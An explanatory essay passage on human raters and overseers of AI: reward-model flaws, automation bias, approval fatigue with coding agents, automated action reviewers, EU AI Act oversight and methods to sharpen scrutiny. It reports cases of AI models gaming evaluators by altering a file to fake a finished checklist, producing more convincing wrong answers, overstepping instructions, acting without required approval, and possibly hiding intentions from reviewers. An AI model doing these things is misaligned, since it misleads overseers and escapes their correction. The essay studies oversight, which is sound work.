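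In training, a wrongful rejection teaches the model to avoid something it did well. Sometimes this is nearly harmless, as when a grader rejects equivalent formulas and the model may just learn to write them in the expected form. But a wrong answer key rewards wrong answers, and a rater who holds a common misconception rewards outputs that repeat it. Raters share such errors, so collecting more labels won't remove them. Ansari and colleagues warn that training on flawed benchmarks can penalise correct reasoning, and advise developers to use methods that tolerate some errors in the feedback.

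More suspicious raters would not fix this, because they would reject even more correct answers. Even careful crowdworkers can misjudge facts because of a bad impression. When Hosking and colleagues mixed in outputs written for a different prompt, crowdworkers marked them as factually wrong more often, although the instructions told them to judge the facts regardless of the request.

### When a computer or an AI gives the reward

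Developers can get some rewards without human raters. A computer can check the final answer to many mathematics problems and run tests on a program. For other tasks, an AI model can judge which output is better.

Developers still use human labels on a large scale, and Cox's report describes projects with more than ten thousand people. Developers publish little about how they weigh the different training signals, so outsiders can't say how much of training depends on human labels. People are presumably hardest to replace for judging advice, explanations and writing, which often have no single correct answer to check against. A rater's preference for confident, polished prose can do the most damage in these areas.

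Automatic checks can miss errors as consistently as people do, even though fatigue and good writing don't affect them. The programs that passed two easy tests and failed most of the others are an example. Checks can also reject correct answers, as they did with the physics problems. A developer who moves from raters to automatic checks still has to work out which errors the checks will miss every time.

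Reward models are AI judges that inherit their raters' preferences. Wen and colleagues describe a study by Singhal and others in which a reward model learned from upvotes on the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. A language model trained with it gave longer answers of lower quality. Wen and colleagues saw a similar effect in their own experiment, where training with the Chatbot Arena reward model made wrong answers more convincing.

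General-purpose language models can also judge answers fairly well when they have a reference answer. In the physics review, two problem sets used graders that followed fixed rules, and 88 of the 130 apparent errors were correct answers that the grader had wrongly rejected. On a third set, graded with a language model's help, this was true of only three of 22. But comparing an answer with a reference is much easier than judging it without one, so this doesn't show that an AI judge would reject a confident falsehood. Lang and Forré mention an experiment by Denison and others in which a language model altered a file and so convinced a simulated evaluator that it had completed a checklist.

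An AI judge also tends to repeat its mistakes, so if it overlooks a certain kind of error once, it will probably overlook it nearly every time. Human labels come from many people with different knowledge, some of whom will notice an error that the rest miss. In the polished-answer example, the raters split 43 to 57, which gives the developer some reason to look more closely at the pair. A single AI judge that missed the error might prefer the wrong answer every time, and its labels would look like complete agreement.

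## Human approval of AI decisions and actions

Several raters may judge the same output, but an overseer usually decides alone. If a programmer lets an AI agent (a model that can use tools and take actions) delete a folder, getting a second opinion afterward won't restore it.

A rater also often has to choose between two outputs, whereas an overseer gets one proposal after another, nearly all of them fine, usually while doing other work. The agent can't proceed with each one until the overseer answers. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, quote a software practitioner who felt that permission requests defeat the point of a fast tool, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

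### One bad action in a thousand

If an overseer answers 200 approval requests a day and one request in 1,000 is harmful, the overseer will see a harmful request every five days on average, and approving everything will be right 99.9% of the time. If reading a request carefully takes 30 seconds, the overseer would have to read for more than eight hours over those five days to catch one harmful action.

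Objecting also discourages overseers. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, an overseer who refuses 60% of harmful requests and 2% of sound ones will make about 20 mistaken refusals and 0.6 correct ones per 1,000 requests. Only about 3% of their objections are justified, so they learn from experience that their doubts are nearly always wrong.

Signal detection theory gives the criterion that keeps the total cost of mistakes lowest:

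c = ln(N/K) / d′

Here N is the number of sound requests for each harmful one, and K is how many times worse it is to approve a harmful request than to refuse a sound one. The table uses an N of 999 and a d′ of 2, which means the overseer is good at recognising harm:

| K | Best c | Harmful requests refused | Sound requests refused per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.45 | 0.7% | Almost none |
| 100 | 1.15 | 44% | 3 |
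| 1,000 | 0.00 | 84% | 32 |

An overseer who considers approving a harmful request and refusing a sound one equally bad should approve more than 99% of the harmful requests, even though they can recognise most of them. Deleting a company's customer database is surely more than 1,000 times worse than a needless refusal, but an overseer who weighs the mistakes that way should refuse 32 sound requests a day. Few people would put up with that many interruptions, especially if their employer would bear the loss from a harmful request.

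People are more likely to miss what they are searching for when it is rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15%. Each frequency is for one kind of item, so a player could find illegal items regularly and still overlook an unusual one. An overseer might likewise watch for deletions and miss a command that publishes a password.

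When targets are rare, the rate of false alarms typically falls along with the rate of hits, according to the psychologist Patrick Cox (2026) in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*. This suggests that searchers demand more evidence and give up sooner. Demanding more evidence can be sensible when targets are rare, but giving up sooner leaves some of the evidence unexamined.

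People catch a larger share of bad actions when those actions are common. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent that handled everyday tasks. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved or refused each action separately blocked about 60% of the seven, whereas the testers in Anthropic's study refused only 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands. The two studies used different tasks and people, and Yan's participants had judged some example actions beforehand, which may have put them on their guard. Still, their oversight clearly helped, since all seven actions would otherwise have gone ahead. An automated reviewer blocked slightly fewer, about 54%.

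### Automation bias

The psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who studied pilots and flight computers in the 1990s, used the term automation bias for errors people make because they rely on an automated recommendation instead of looking for evidence themselves. In a simulated engine fire that Mosier and other researchers reported in 1992, an automated checklist wrongly advised pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. Three quarters of them did so, compared with a quarter of those who used a paper checklist. The pilots who followed the wrong instruction made what is called a commission error.

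In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured both commission errors and omission errors (missing what the system does not flag). Eighty students tracked a target with a joystick while watching a map and four gauges. They had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. It failed to announce six events and gave wrong instructions for another six. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right.

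| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

The students followed about two thirds of the aid's wrong instructions, even though an accurate gauge or map was on the same screen. Too much faith in the aid does not explain these errors, because the students thought it was right about 82% of the time, below its true accuracy of 94%.

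The aid also improved their overall score, because it helped with 11 routine events and led them to get only about six of the others wrong. Whether it is worth using depends on which events it gets wrong. If it fails mostly in emergencies, crashes could increase even as the score rises.

Skitka found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events and follow wrong instructions. Two overseers who each independently caught 13.6% of dangerous commands would together catch about 25%, but if each assumes the other is checking, the second adds little.

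Making someone responsible does not reliably solve the problem either. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues told professional pilots that they would have to account for their performance, and this made no significant difference. The pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked more and made fewer errors, but careful people may be more likely to feel accountable.

### Radiologists and a wrong suggestion

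Medical experts make commission errors too. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale for breast imaging. Each image came with a rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The last column here combines the published rates for those 40 images:

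| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Accepting every suggestion unread would have given 70% accuracy. The very experienced radiologists corrected five or six of the 12 wrong suggestions, but they also overrode about five of the 28 right ones, so their oversight hardly changed the overall accuracy. The other two groups would have done better by accepting every suggestion.

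This doesn't mean that radiologists should accept whatever software suggests. No hospital would knowingly use a system that was wrong 30% of the time, and the researchers chose where the errors fell, so a real system's errors might be easier or harder to spot. Human judgement and AI can also work well together. In the tumour-cell experiment, pathologists made smaller errors with AI estimates than without them.

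### How people answer an agent's requests

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests, close to the 93% that Anthropic reported earlier in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Both figures leave out actions that never led to a request. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point turned the requests off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the requests turned off.

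Practitioners describe themselves as fairly careful. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 107 answered questions about permissions. Of these, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. About three quarters said they check more closely when a request is to write, delete or gain extra privileges. The testers, a different group of people, approved most of the planted commands, which is a reason to doubt such self-reports.

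People who carefully review an AI agent's code may still approve its actions with little scrutiny. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Reading the code afterwards can't replace reviewing the actions, because an action that deletes data or exposes a password may leave no trace in the code. Developers who knew of security incidents or risky practices approved actions without close review more often than those who knew of none. This may be because heavy users of agents see more incidents and also have more requests to review.

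Users can't judge some requests from the information shown. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had set the agent to approve everything automatically. In 31, the request didn't make clear what the command would do. For example, the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine but runs whatever the script contains. Even a suspicious overseer can't tell whether the script is harmful without seeing what is inside it.

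Users may also misjudge which actions they are supervising. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) reports that, in a test, Claude created an email draft without asking, even though the setting was "Needs approval". An automated reviewer had apparently allowed it. A draft is harmless, but users who believe they approve every action have no reason to look for actions they weren't shown.

### Habit or justified trust

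An overseer who approves 97% of requests may have justified trust or may be approving by habit. Justified trust rests on good evidence that a certain kind of request is sound, and an overseer who has it would still refuse a clearly dangerous request, whereas one who approves by habit would approve it regardless of what it contained.

A reviewer's approval rate says little about how well it catches dangerous actions. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second AI agent that answers permission requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It approves about 99% of real requests, but it refused 90% of test cases in which an agent went dangerously beyond its instructions. It approves a larger share of requests than Claude Code's users do and apparently still catches far more of the dangerous actions, although the two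 companies used different tests.

Experienced users grant agents more freedom. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% by a user's 750th session. The share of turns that users interrupt also rises, from about 5% to 9%. Anthropic concludes that experienced users actively monitor the agent instead of approving its actions in advance.

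That is plausible, but someone who has turned off permission requests can only object by interrupting the agent, so some of the increase may be objections that users previously made by refusing a request. Many interruptions also have little to do with safety. Users most often interrupted to supply technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

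*SWE-chat* (2026) studied real coding sessions and found that users interrupted the agent or pushed back on 50.2% of prompts, mostly by correcting the agent after it had finished its turn. These users were clearly paying attention. Late correction is usually good enough, since Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of agents' actions are irreversible, but it doesn't help when the agent has already done something irreversible, such as wiping a disk.

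Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, try to separate habit from trust by following 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared body of code. They compared the first tenth of each person's reviews with the last tenth:

| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Changes requested | 11.2% | 5.6% |
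| Comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

Over roughly the same months, approvals of human programmers' pull requests in the same projects fell, so reviewers had not simply become more lenient in general. The size of the agents' pull requests hardly changed. Yu and colleagues think habit explains the trend better than justified trust does. They argue that reviewers who trusted the code for good reason would have kept inspecting it as thoroughly, but the drop in comments suggests that reviewers inspected it less thoroughly.

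But good code needs fewer comments, and reviewers have less to say about changes they approve. The agents received updates during the study, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure code quality. They also argue that reviewers' experience mattered more than the date, but each reviewer gains experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate. The study shows that reviewers changed, but not that they were wrong to, so Anthropic's planted commands remain the better evidence of habit.

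### Developers replace the human reviewer

The automated check that Claude Code now uses by default blocked 89% of the 1,053 commands that Anthropic planted in its test. The check and the testers both stopped 137, the check alone stopped 800, the testers alone stopped six, and 110 got past both. Adding the testers to the check would therefore have raised the total from 937 to 943. At their overall rate of 13.6%, the testers would have stopped about 16 of the 116 commands that the check missed, so those commands seem to have been even harder for them to catch than the rest.

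Anthropic compared its check with the way people typically click through requests, which is a low standard. In earlier tests, the check missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had overstepped. In the cases it missed, it usually detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. A user who asks Claude to "clean up the PR", for example, has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The company says the check is no replacement for careful human review of high-stakes infrastructure.

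OpenAI made a similar change to Codex for similar reasons. Trębacz and colleagues report that users who were tired of approval requests had been turning off all restrictions or allowing every command that began with "python". Codex can now work freely inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and a second agent reviews only actions that reach outside it. In an example based on OpenAI's own use, 720 of 10,000 actions reached outside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. Codex found a safer alternative for four of those seven and asked the user about the other three. Before the change, it would have asked the user about all 720.

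A user who gets three requests instead of 720 has time to read them. However, nobody reviews the other 9,280 actions as they happen, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could do harm inside the sandbox or make a harmful request look innocent.

Getting fewer requests doesn't guarantee that people read them more carefully. In Yan's study, another group first set a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules. Their requests fell from 18 to about 11, but they blocked only about 40% of the actions that went too far, compared with 60% among people who decided on every action separately. Of the 148 such actions that went ahead, they had personally approved 133.

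### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act deals with human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. It mostly binds providers, the organisations that develop a system or put it on the market under their own name. Providers must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely on the system too much, which the article calls automation bias.

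Article 26 sets out the main duties of deployers, the organisations that use the system. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A stricter rule applies to systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. At least two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, although the law allows exceptions in policing, migration and border control.

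None of these duties applies yet. A 2026 amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Coding agents used for ordinary programming would generally not count as high-risk.

Knowing about automation bias is a weak safeguard by itself. Skitka's students knew their aid could be wrong and followed it anyway, and a third of the practitioners in Salerno and colleagues' survey knew they had become less careful. In the study of two-person crews, training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. The rule on facial recognition is more promising because it requires two separate confirmations, whereas members of a crew can leave the checking to each other. But the second person has a reason to look less closely if they know the first has confirmed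 the match.

Article 14 does not require a person to approve each action. Overseers must be able to intervene, so a provider could argue that automated review with a working stop button is enough for some systems. The article also does not set a share of errors that overseers must catch, so it is unclear how anyone would show that oversight is effective.

### Whether a human overseer makes a system safer

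Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. People are bad at the oversight these rules require, and the promise of a human check makes it easier to justify using an inadequate system.

Suppose that a benefits agency will accept at most five serious errors in 10,000 decisions, and that its new software makes ten. The agency appoints overseers and starts using the software, assuming that they will catch half of the errors. If they catch only 14%, between eight and nine errors get through, and the agency is using a system it would have rejected if it had known how few the overseers would catch. When someone loses their income by mistake, the agency can also blame the overseer who clicked "approve", although hardly anyone in that position would have noticed the error.

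One reply is that Article 14 requires effective oversight, so an agency whose overseers miss most of the errors hasn't met the requirement. This is a good answer only if somebody measures what the overseers catch. Otherwise an agency can point to a trained person, a stop button and a warning about automation bias, and nobody will know whether they help. Green similarly proposes that agencies show, before using an algorithm, that it suits the task and that the planned oversight works.

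Besides spotting rare errors in a long queue, overseers can review decisions that people contest. A person who has lost their benefits can bring a payslip to an official with the authority to reverse the decision. The official then has evidence and a reason to doubt the software, both of which the overseer who first approved the decision lacked. Such reviews protect only people who know they can complain and are able to, and only after the harm has begun.

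Removing the overseers would not solve the agency's problem either, because all ten errors would get through if the agency kept the software and changed nothing else.

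## Ways to make evaluators scrutinise more

Telling people to be suspicious is the easiest way to make them catch more errors, but they will probably reject more correct outputs too. A better method would raise sensitivity, which is their ability to tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. Measuring sensitivity requires the rejection rates for both kinds of output, but experiments often publish only one of them or an average of the two.

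### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Cognitive forcing adds a step that makes people think before they can accept an answer. The idea comes from fields such as medicine, where a doctor might have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested it on 199 people who looked at pictures of meals and picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate. A simulated AI suggested an ingredient and was wrong on a quarter of the pictures. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others saw them only after clicking a button, waiting 30 seconds, or giving their own answer, which they could then change.

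The third column here is approximate, and follows from the published averages:

| | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct when the AI was right | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 40% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 72% | 56% |
| Cognitive forcing | 27% | 67% | 57% |

Forcing reduced how often people followed wrong suggestions from 64% to 48%. It also seems to have made them reject a few more right ones, which is why overall accuracy hardly changed. If a wrong suggestion is treated as the signal to detect, sensitivity (d′) rises from about 0.2 to 0.5 and the response criterion (c) falls from about 0.5 to 0.2, so people became better at telling wrong suggestions from right ones and more willing to reject suggestions in general. On pictures where the suggestion was wrong, they still did much worse than people who had no AI.

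The three kinds of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a delay. People found the forcing versions more complex. The benefit went mainly to people who enjoy thinking hard, a trait called need for cognition. When the AI was wrong, the share of these people who got the whole task right, including the best replacement for the ingredient, rose from 2% to 11%. For everyone else it rose from 3% to 6%, a difference that could be due to chance.

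A later experiment, Dong Yan's *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* (2026), tested the effect of answering first on its own. Trainee teachers were given 12 classroom scenarios, each with an AI recommendation, and had to choose both a teaching plan and the reason for it. Half the recommendations were misleading. With misleading advice, the odds of a correct answer were 1.9 times as high for those who answered before seeing the recommendation. If 40% of the others were correct, about 56% of those who answered first would be. With good advice, the odds were 0.82 times as high, a difference that could be chance. If 80% of the others were correct, about 77% of those who answered first would be, with a margin of error from 71% to 82%.

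Even a small loss on good advice matters when most advice is good. Suppose that answering first raises accuracy by 16 percentage points when the AI is wrong and lowers it by 3 when the AI is right. If the AI is wrong half the time, overall accuracy rises by 6.5 points. If it is wrong 5% of the time, overall accuracy falls by about 2 points, although people catch more errors. Answering first may still be worthwhile if errors are dangerous.

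In Swaroop and colleagues' alien experiment, answering before seeing the AI's answer reduced overreliance under time pressure but made people about a third slower. It would slow raters far more if they had to write their own 500-word answer. They could instead read only the prompt and list the facts a good answer should contain, though these experiments did not test that.

Methods meant to force evaluators to scrutinise AI outputs do not always work. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 people who judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent. Three such methods failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition.

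Another method is to have evaluators answer questions about the AI's work before they judge it. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, had 214 people review AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained planted errors. One group had to identify the assumptions behind each step of the plan, another had to say how the result would change if a key step were different, and a third did both.

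People asked to look for assumptions accepted fewer flawed drafts than people asked "what if" questions (p = 0.008), but neither group differed reliably from people asked no questions. When Ghosh and colleagues adjusted for differences between participants and tasks, the odds of accurate feedback with the assumptions questions were less than half the odds with no questions. They still conclude that the assumptions questions reduced overreliance most effectively, which is hard to accept when the two analyses disagree about whether those questions helped. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, so their opinion is a poor guide to which questions work.

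### Reading claims as questions

A rating form could easily turn "Krypton was discovered in 1896" into "Was krypton discovered in 1896?" In *“Questioning” the truth effect*, Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) tested whether phrasing claims as questions weakens the illusory truth effect, in which repeated claims seem truer. People read trivia such as "The largest lithium deposits in the world are located in Bolivia", and later rated the truth of these claims and some new ones.

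In the largest of three experiments, with 325 people, repetition raised the perceived truth of claims by 1.04 standard deviations when people first read them as statements and by 0.31 when they first read them as questions. Questions reduced the effect even when people later judged the same claims as statements. In another experiment, where everyone read a mix of statements and questions, the effect of repetition was 0.31 for statements and 0.16 for questions.

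In the first two experiments, questions reduced belief in repeated claims but not in new ones, so they did more than make people generally suspicious. But half of the claims were true, and Mattavelli and colleagues did not test whether people became better at telling true claims from false ones. Few participants knew the answers, so a question probably made them doubt repeated true claims about as much as repeated false ones. That doubt could still help a rater who sees the same wrong date in two answers and takes the second as confirmation of the first, but the rater would have to look up the date to know it is wrong.

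Mattavelli and colleagues also describe a study by Brashier and others in which people read claims as fact-checkers, focusing on accuracy. Reading this way eliminated the effect of repetition only when people already knew something about the subject.

### Sources, evidence and explanations

A suspicious evaluator needs something to check the output against. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, compared three kinds of help. They asked 162 people to check answers, such as where a study took place, that an AI had supposedly extracted from news articles about endangered animals. About 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the whole article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw an AI-written explanation.

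The acceptance rates for wrong and right answers, and the d′ and c based on them, are calculated from the published averages:

| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgement | 46 | 33 | 25 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 26% | 19% | 60% |
| Right answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| All judgements correct | 86% | 83% | 81% |
| d′ | 1.97 | 1.87 | 1.83 |
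| c | 0.35 | 0.07 | 1.15 |

People with the AI explanation accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as people with the article. But d′, which measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones, was nearly the same for all three groups. The explanation mostly made people more reluctant to reject anything, while the paragraphs made them more willing to reject both right and wrong answers. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly, so a developer who looked only at accuracy and speed would choose the explanation, even though people who saw it accepted the most wrong answers.

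The participants had some reason to defer to the explanation. They couldn't open the article, so they had only the explanation to rely on, and the researchers had told them that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct. In fact, the researchers had instructed that AI to justify the answer, though it sometimes explained why a wrong answer was wrong. A tool instructed to look for mistakes might do better.

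The three groups were about equally accurate on short facts, but on lists and summaries, people with the whole article did better than people with the explanation, presumably because a short explanation leaves out things they needed to check.

Experts also accept wrong suggestions. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and crowd workers made more wrong decisions when they saw a wrong AI suggestion than when they saw none, whether the suggestion came alone, with written reasons or with highlighted text. When a wrong suggestion came alone, tutors made the wrong decision 66% of the time and crowd workers 76% of the time.

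Explanations can help when they make checking easier. *AI Watchdog* summarises five experiments with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only if checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. One would expect this if people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit.

The same reasoning suggests putting evidence where people can easily read it. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. They could open two pieces of evidence with a click in the same window. 64% of participants opened both for every claim, whereas only about 10% to 28% of people clicked in earlier studies that used links to outside pages.

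Participants used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% when it was wrong. Written explanations did not significantly change these rates, and d′ was about 1.0 with or without them. But participants were more likely to open all the evidence without an explanation (83%) than with either of the two kinds of explanation (55% and 57%). Everyone had access to the evidence, so the experiment can't show how much the evidence improved their decisions. Participants also had unusually good conditions, with five minutes per claim and no task other than judging the AI.

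*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing how seeing evidence affects raters in a real rating job. At Google DeepMind, the researchers had raters judge the accuracy of sentences written by Gemini. An AI fact-checker searched the web, quoted evidence, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. For the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was lowest, and its verdicts were right only about 60% of the time, the researchers varied how much of its work the raters saw.

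Raters who saw only the search results and quotations judged 79.3% of sentences correctly when the fact-checker's verdict was right and 64.0% when it was wrong. Raters without help judged 71.3% and 61.5% correctly. Adding the fact-checker's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right, but made raters significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong.

Evidence alone therefore helped without misleading people, which is rare. But these figures depend on whether the fact-checker was right, not on whether the Gemini sentence was accurate, so they don't show whether raters accepted fewer false sentences, more true ones, or both.

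The benefit also disappeared with practice. When the researchers returned to the same pool of raters later, unaided accuracy across all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence no longer helped with the difficult sentences, and showing the fact-checker's reasoning, verdicts and confidence made raters less accurate. A developer who tests a display on new raters therefore can't assume it will still help them months later.

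Developers can also use an AI's confidence to decide which outputs people should check. Jain and colleagues accepted an AI fact-checker's verdict when it was confident and used the raters' majority verdict otherwise. When the raters had evidence to help them, this method was 91.3% accurate, compared with 87.7% for the fact-checker alone.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller gain from the same idea. On a mixture of tasks, combining people with GPT-5-mini gave 69.3% accuracy, compared with 68.9% for the model alone. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence was little help in identifying those questions. In detecting deception, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that reliable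 measures of confidence are harder to get from language models than from earlier predictive systems.

### Critiques and debates

A critique model looks for errors in another model's output and describes them to the rater. The rater can then check one sentence instead of searching a long answer for mistakes. For example, if a critique corrects the year of krypton's discovery from 1896 to 1898, the rater knows to look up that date.

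A rater who is given a critique of an AI's answer may accept the critique by default instead of the answer. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, warns that a rater who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, in which case the human adds nothing.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 answers are wrong, and that a critique model objects to 80% of the wrong answers and 10% of the right ones. It makes 40 justified objections and 95 unjustified ones. A rater who accepts every objection will reject 95 right answers. A rater who looks up each disputed point, and confirms 90% of the justified objections and dismisses 80% of the unjustified ones, will reject 36 wrong answers and only 19 right ones. That raises d′ from 2.1 for the critique model alone to 2.6 for the model and rater together. The critique model doesn't object to the other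 ten wrong answers, so a rater who assumes that answers without objections are right will miss them all.

Early results with real critiques were mixed. Jain and colleagues report that CriticGPT, a critique model OpenAI researchers described in 2024, outperformed individual people, but that people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone. They didn't correct enough of its mistakes to improve on its results.

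In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a person decides between them. Each model is meant to expose the other's errors, so that the judge can follow the dispute even if they couldn't answer the question alone. According to Jain and colleagues, early experiments found that debate helped only when the debaters knew something the judge didn't, for example because only they could read the relevant text.

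Jain and colleagues also tested a simple debate with their own raters. Two versions of the fact-checker argued for opposite verdicts, each with evidence and reasoning. The debate didn't mislead raters the way a single argument had, but it didn't help them either. When the fact-checker's usual verdict was right, raters who read the debate did no better than unaided ones. Jain and colleagues suggest that raters may have ignored the debate. However, each side spoke only once and couldn't rebut the other, and rebuttals are the part of a debate most likely to expose a bad argument.

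Xu and colleagues tried something similar by showing people the AI's two most likely answers to a difficult question, with a short explanation of each. Accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as for the AI alone. The gain was 17.4 percentage points when the AI's top answer was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. The researchers take this as evidence of overreliance, but people did no worse with the wrong suggestions than without them. More worryingly, participants tended to settle on the first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct. In a debate, the model that goes first might gain a similar advantage.

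The researchers also had the AI divide questions into smaller ones and passed the parts it was unsure about to people. This raised accuracy by 25 points on questions about long texts but didn't help with detecting deception. Given a conversation in which an AI might be behaving suspiciously, the model created subtasks about the conversation's subject, such as gardening, and none about whether the AI was being deceptive. If an AI chooses the parts of a task, people can check every part correctly and still miss the problem.

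### Recording the verdict

Some methods change what evaluators record or what happens afterwards. The simplest is an "unsure" button, which removed the bias towards "truth" in Street and Kingstone's experiment. Jain and colleagues gave their raters a similar option, "Can't confidently assess", but asked them to avoid it and counted it as a mistake. Every rater had the option, so the study doesn't show its effect. A developer who wants raters to admit uncertainty would have to stop penalising it, and then deal with raters who choose "unsure" to save effort.

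Confidence ratings keep more information, but their timing matters. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people answered questions, rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and then saw an AI's answer. When the AI disagreed, they switched to its answer 82% of the time if they had rated their confidence 1, and 36% of the time if they had rated it 5. Ratings given before people see the AI's answer can therefore suggest which verdicts are likely to depend on it.

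Evaluators' confidence ratings, given after their verdicts, may reveal little about whether they missed errors. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, people given AI explanations missed more than twice as many errors as people given the whole article, but the two groups were about equally confident (4.2 and 4.1 out of 5). A developer who sent only low-confidence verdicts to a second rater would probably miss many of the errors that the first rater overlooked because of the explanations.

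Planted errors test evaluators directly. A developer mixes outputs with known mistakes into the normal work, counts how many of them evaluators catch, and then shows evaluators the ones they missed, which is feedback that real errors seldom provide. Planting also gives overseers more to catch. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, adding 20 harmless imitations per 1,000 requests gives an overseer something to catch about once every 50 requests.

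The developer should also plant some correct outputs that look suspicious. Otherwise, an evaluator can do well on the test by rejecting anything odd, and nobody will see the false alarms. The test also needs enough planted errors. If an evaluator catches 12 of 20, their true rate could easily be 20 points higher or lower than 60%. With 100, the margin is about 10 points. If the planted errors all look alike, evaluators may learn to recognise them without getting better at finding real ones.

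Anthropic planted dangerous commands to measure how often testers caught them, but didn't test whether repeated planting and feedback would make testers more careful. The best evidence that feedback helps comes from Shaw and Nave's chatbot experiment, which combined feedback with pay.

Payment for errors found is easy to get wrong. Suppose that a rater earns $1 for each real error they flag and loses nothing for a false alarm. They should flag everything. With a penalty for false alarms, flagging pays if

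p × reward > (1 − p) × penalty

where p is the chance that the output is wrong. With a reward of $1 and a penalty of 25 cents, a rater should flag anything with more than a 20% chance of being wrong. With a penalty of $1, they should wait until it is more likely wrong than right. The payment directly sets the criterion, but it raises sensitivity only if it leads people to look harder and looking harder helps. Extra pay for right verdicts didn't stop false arguments from convincing most of the readers in Wen and colleagues' study.

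The developer can pay evaluators for finding errors only if somebody establishes which outputs were wrong. That limits the method to planted errors, outputs that experts have also checked, and mistakes that are discovered later.

### Proofs that a computer checks

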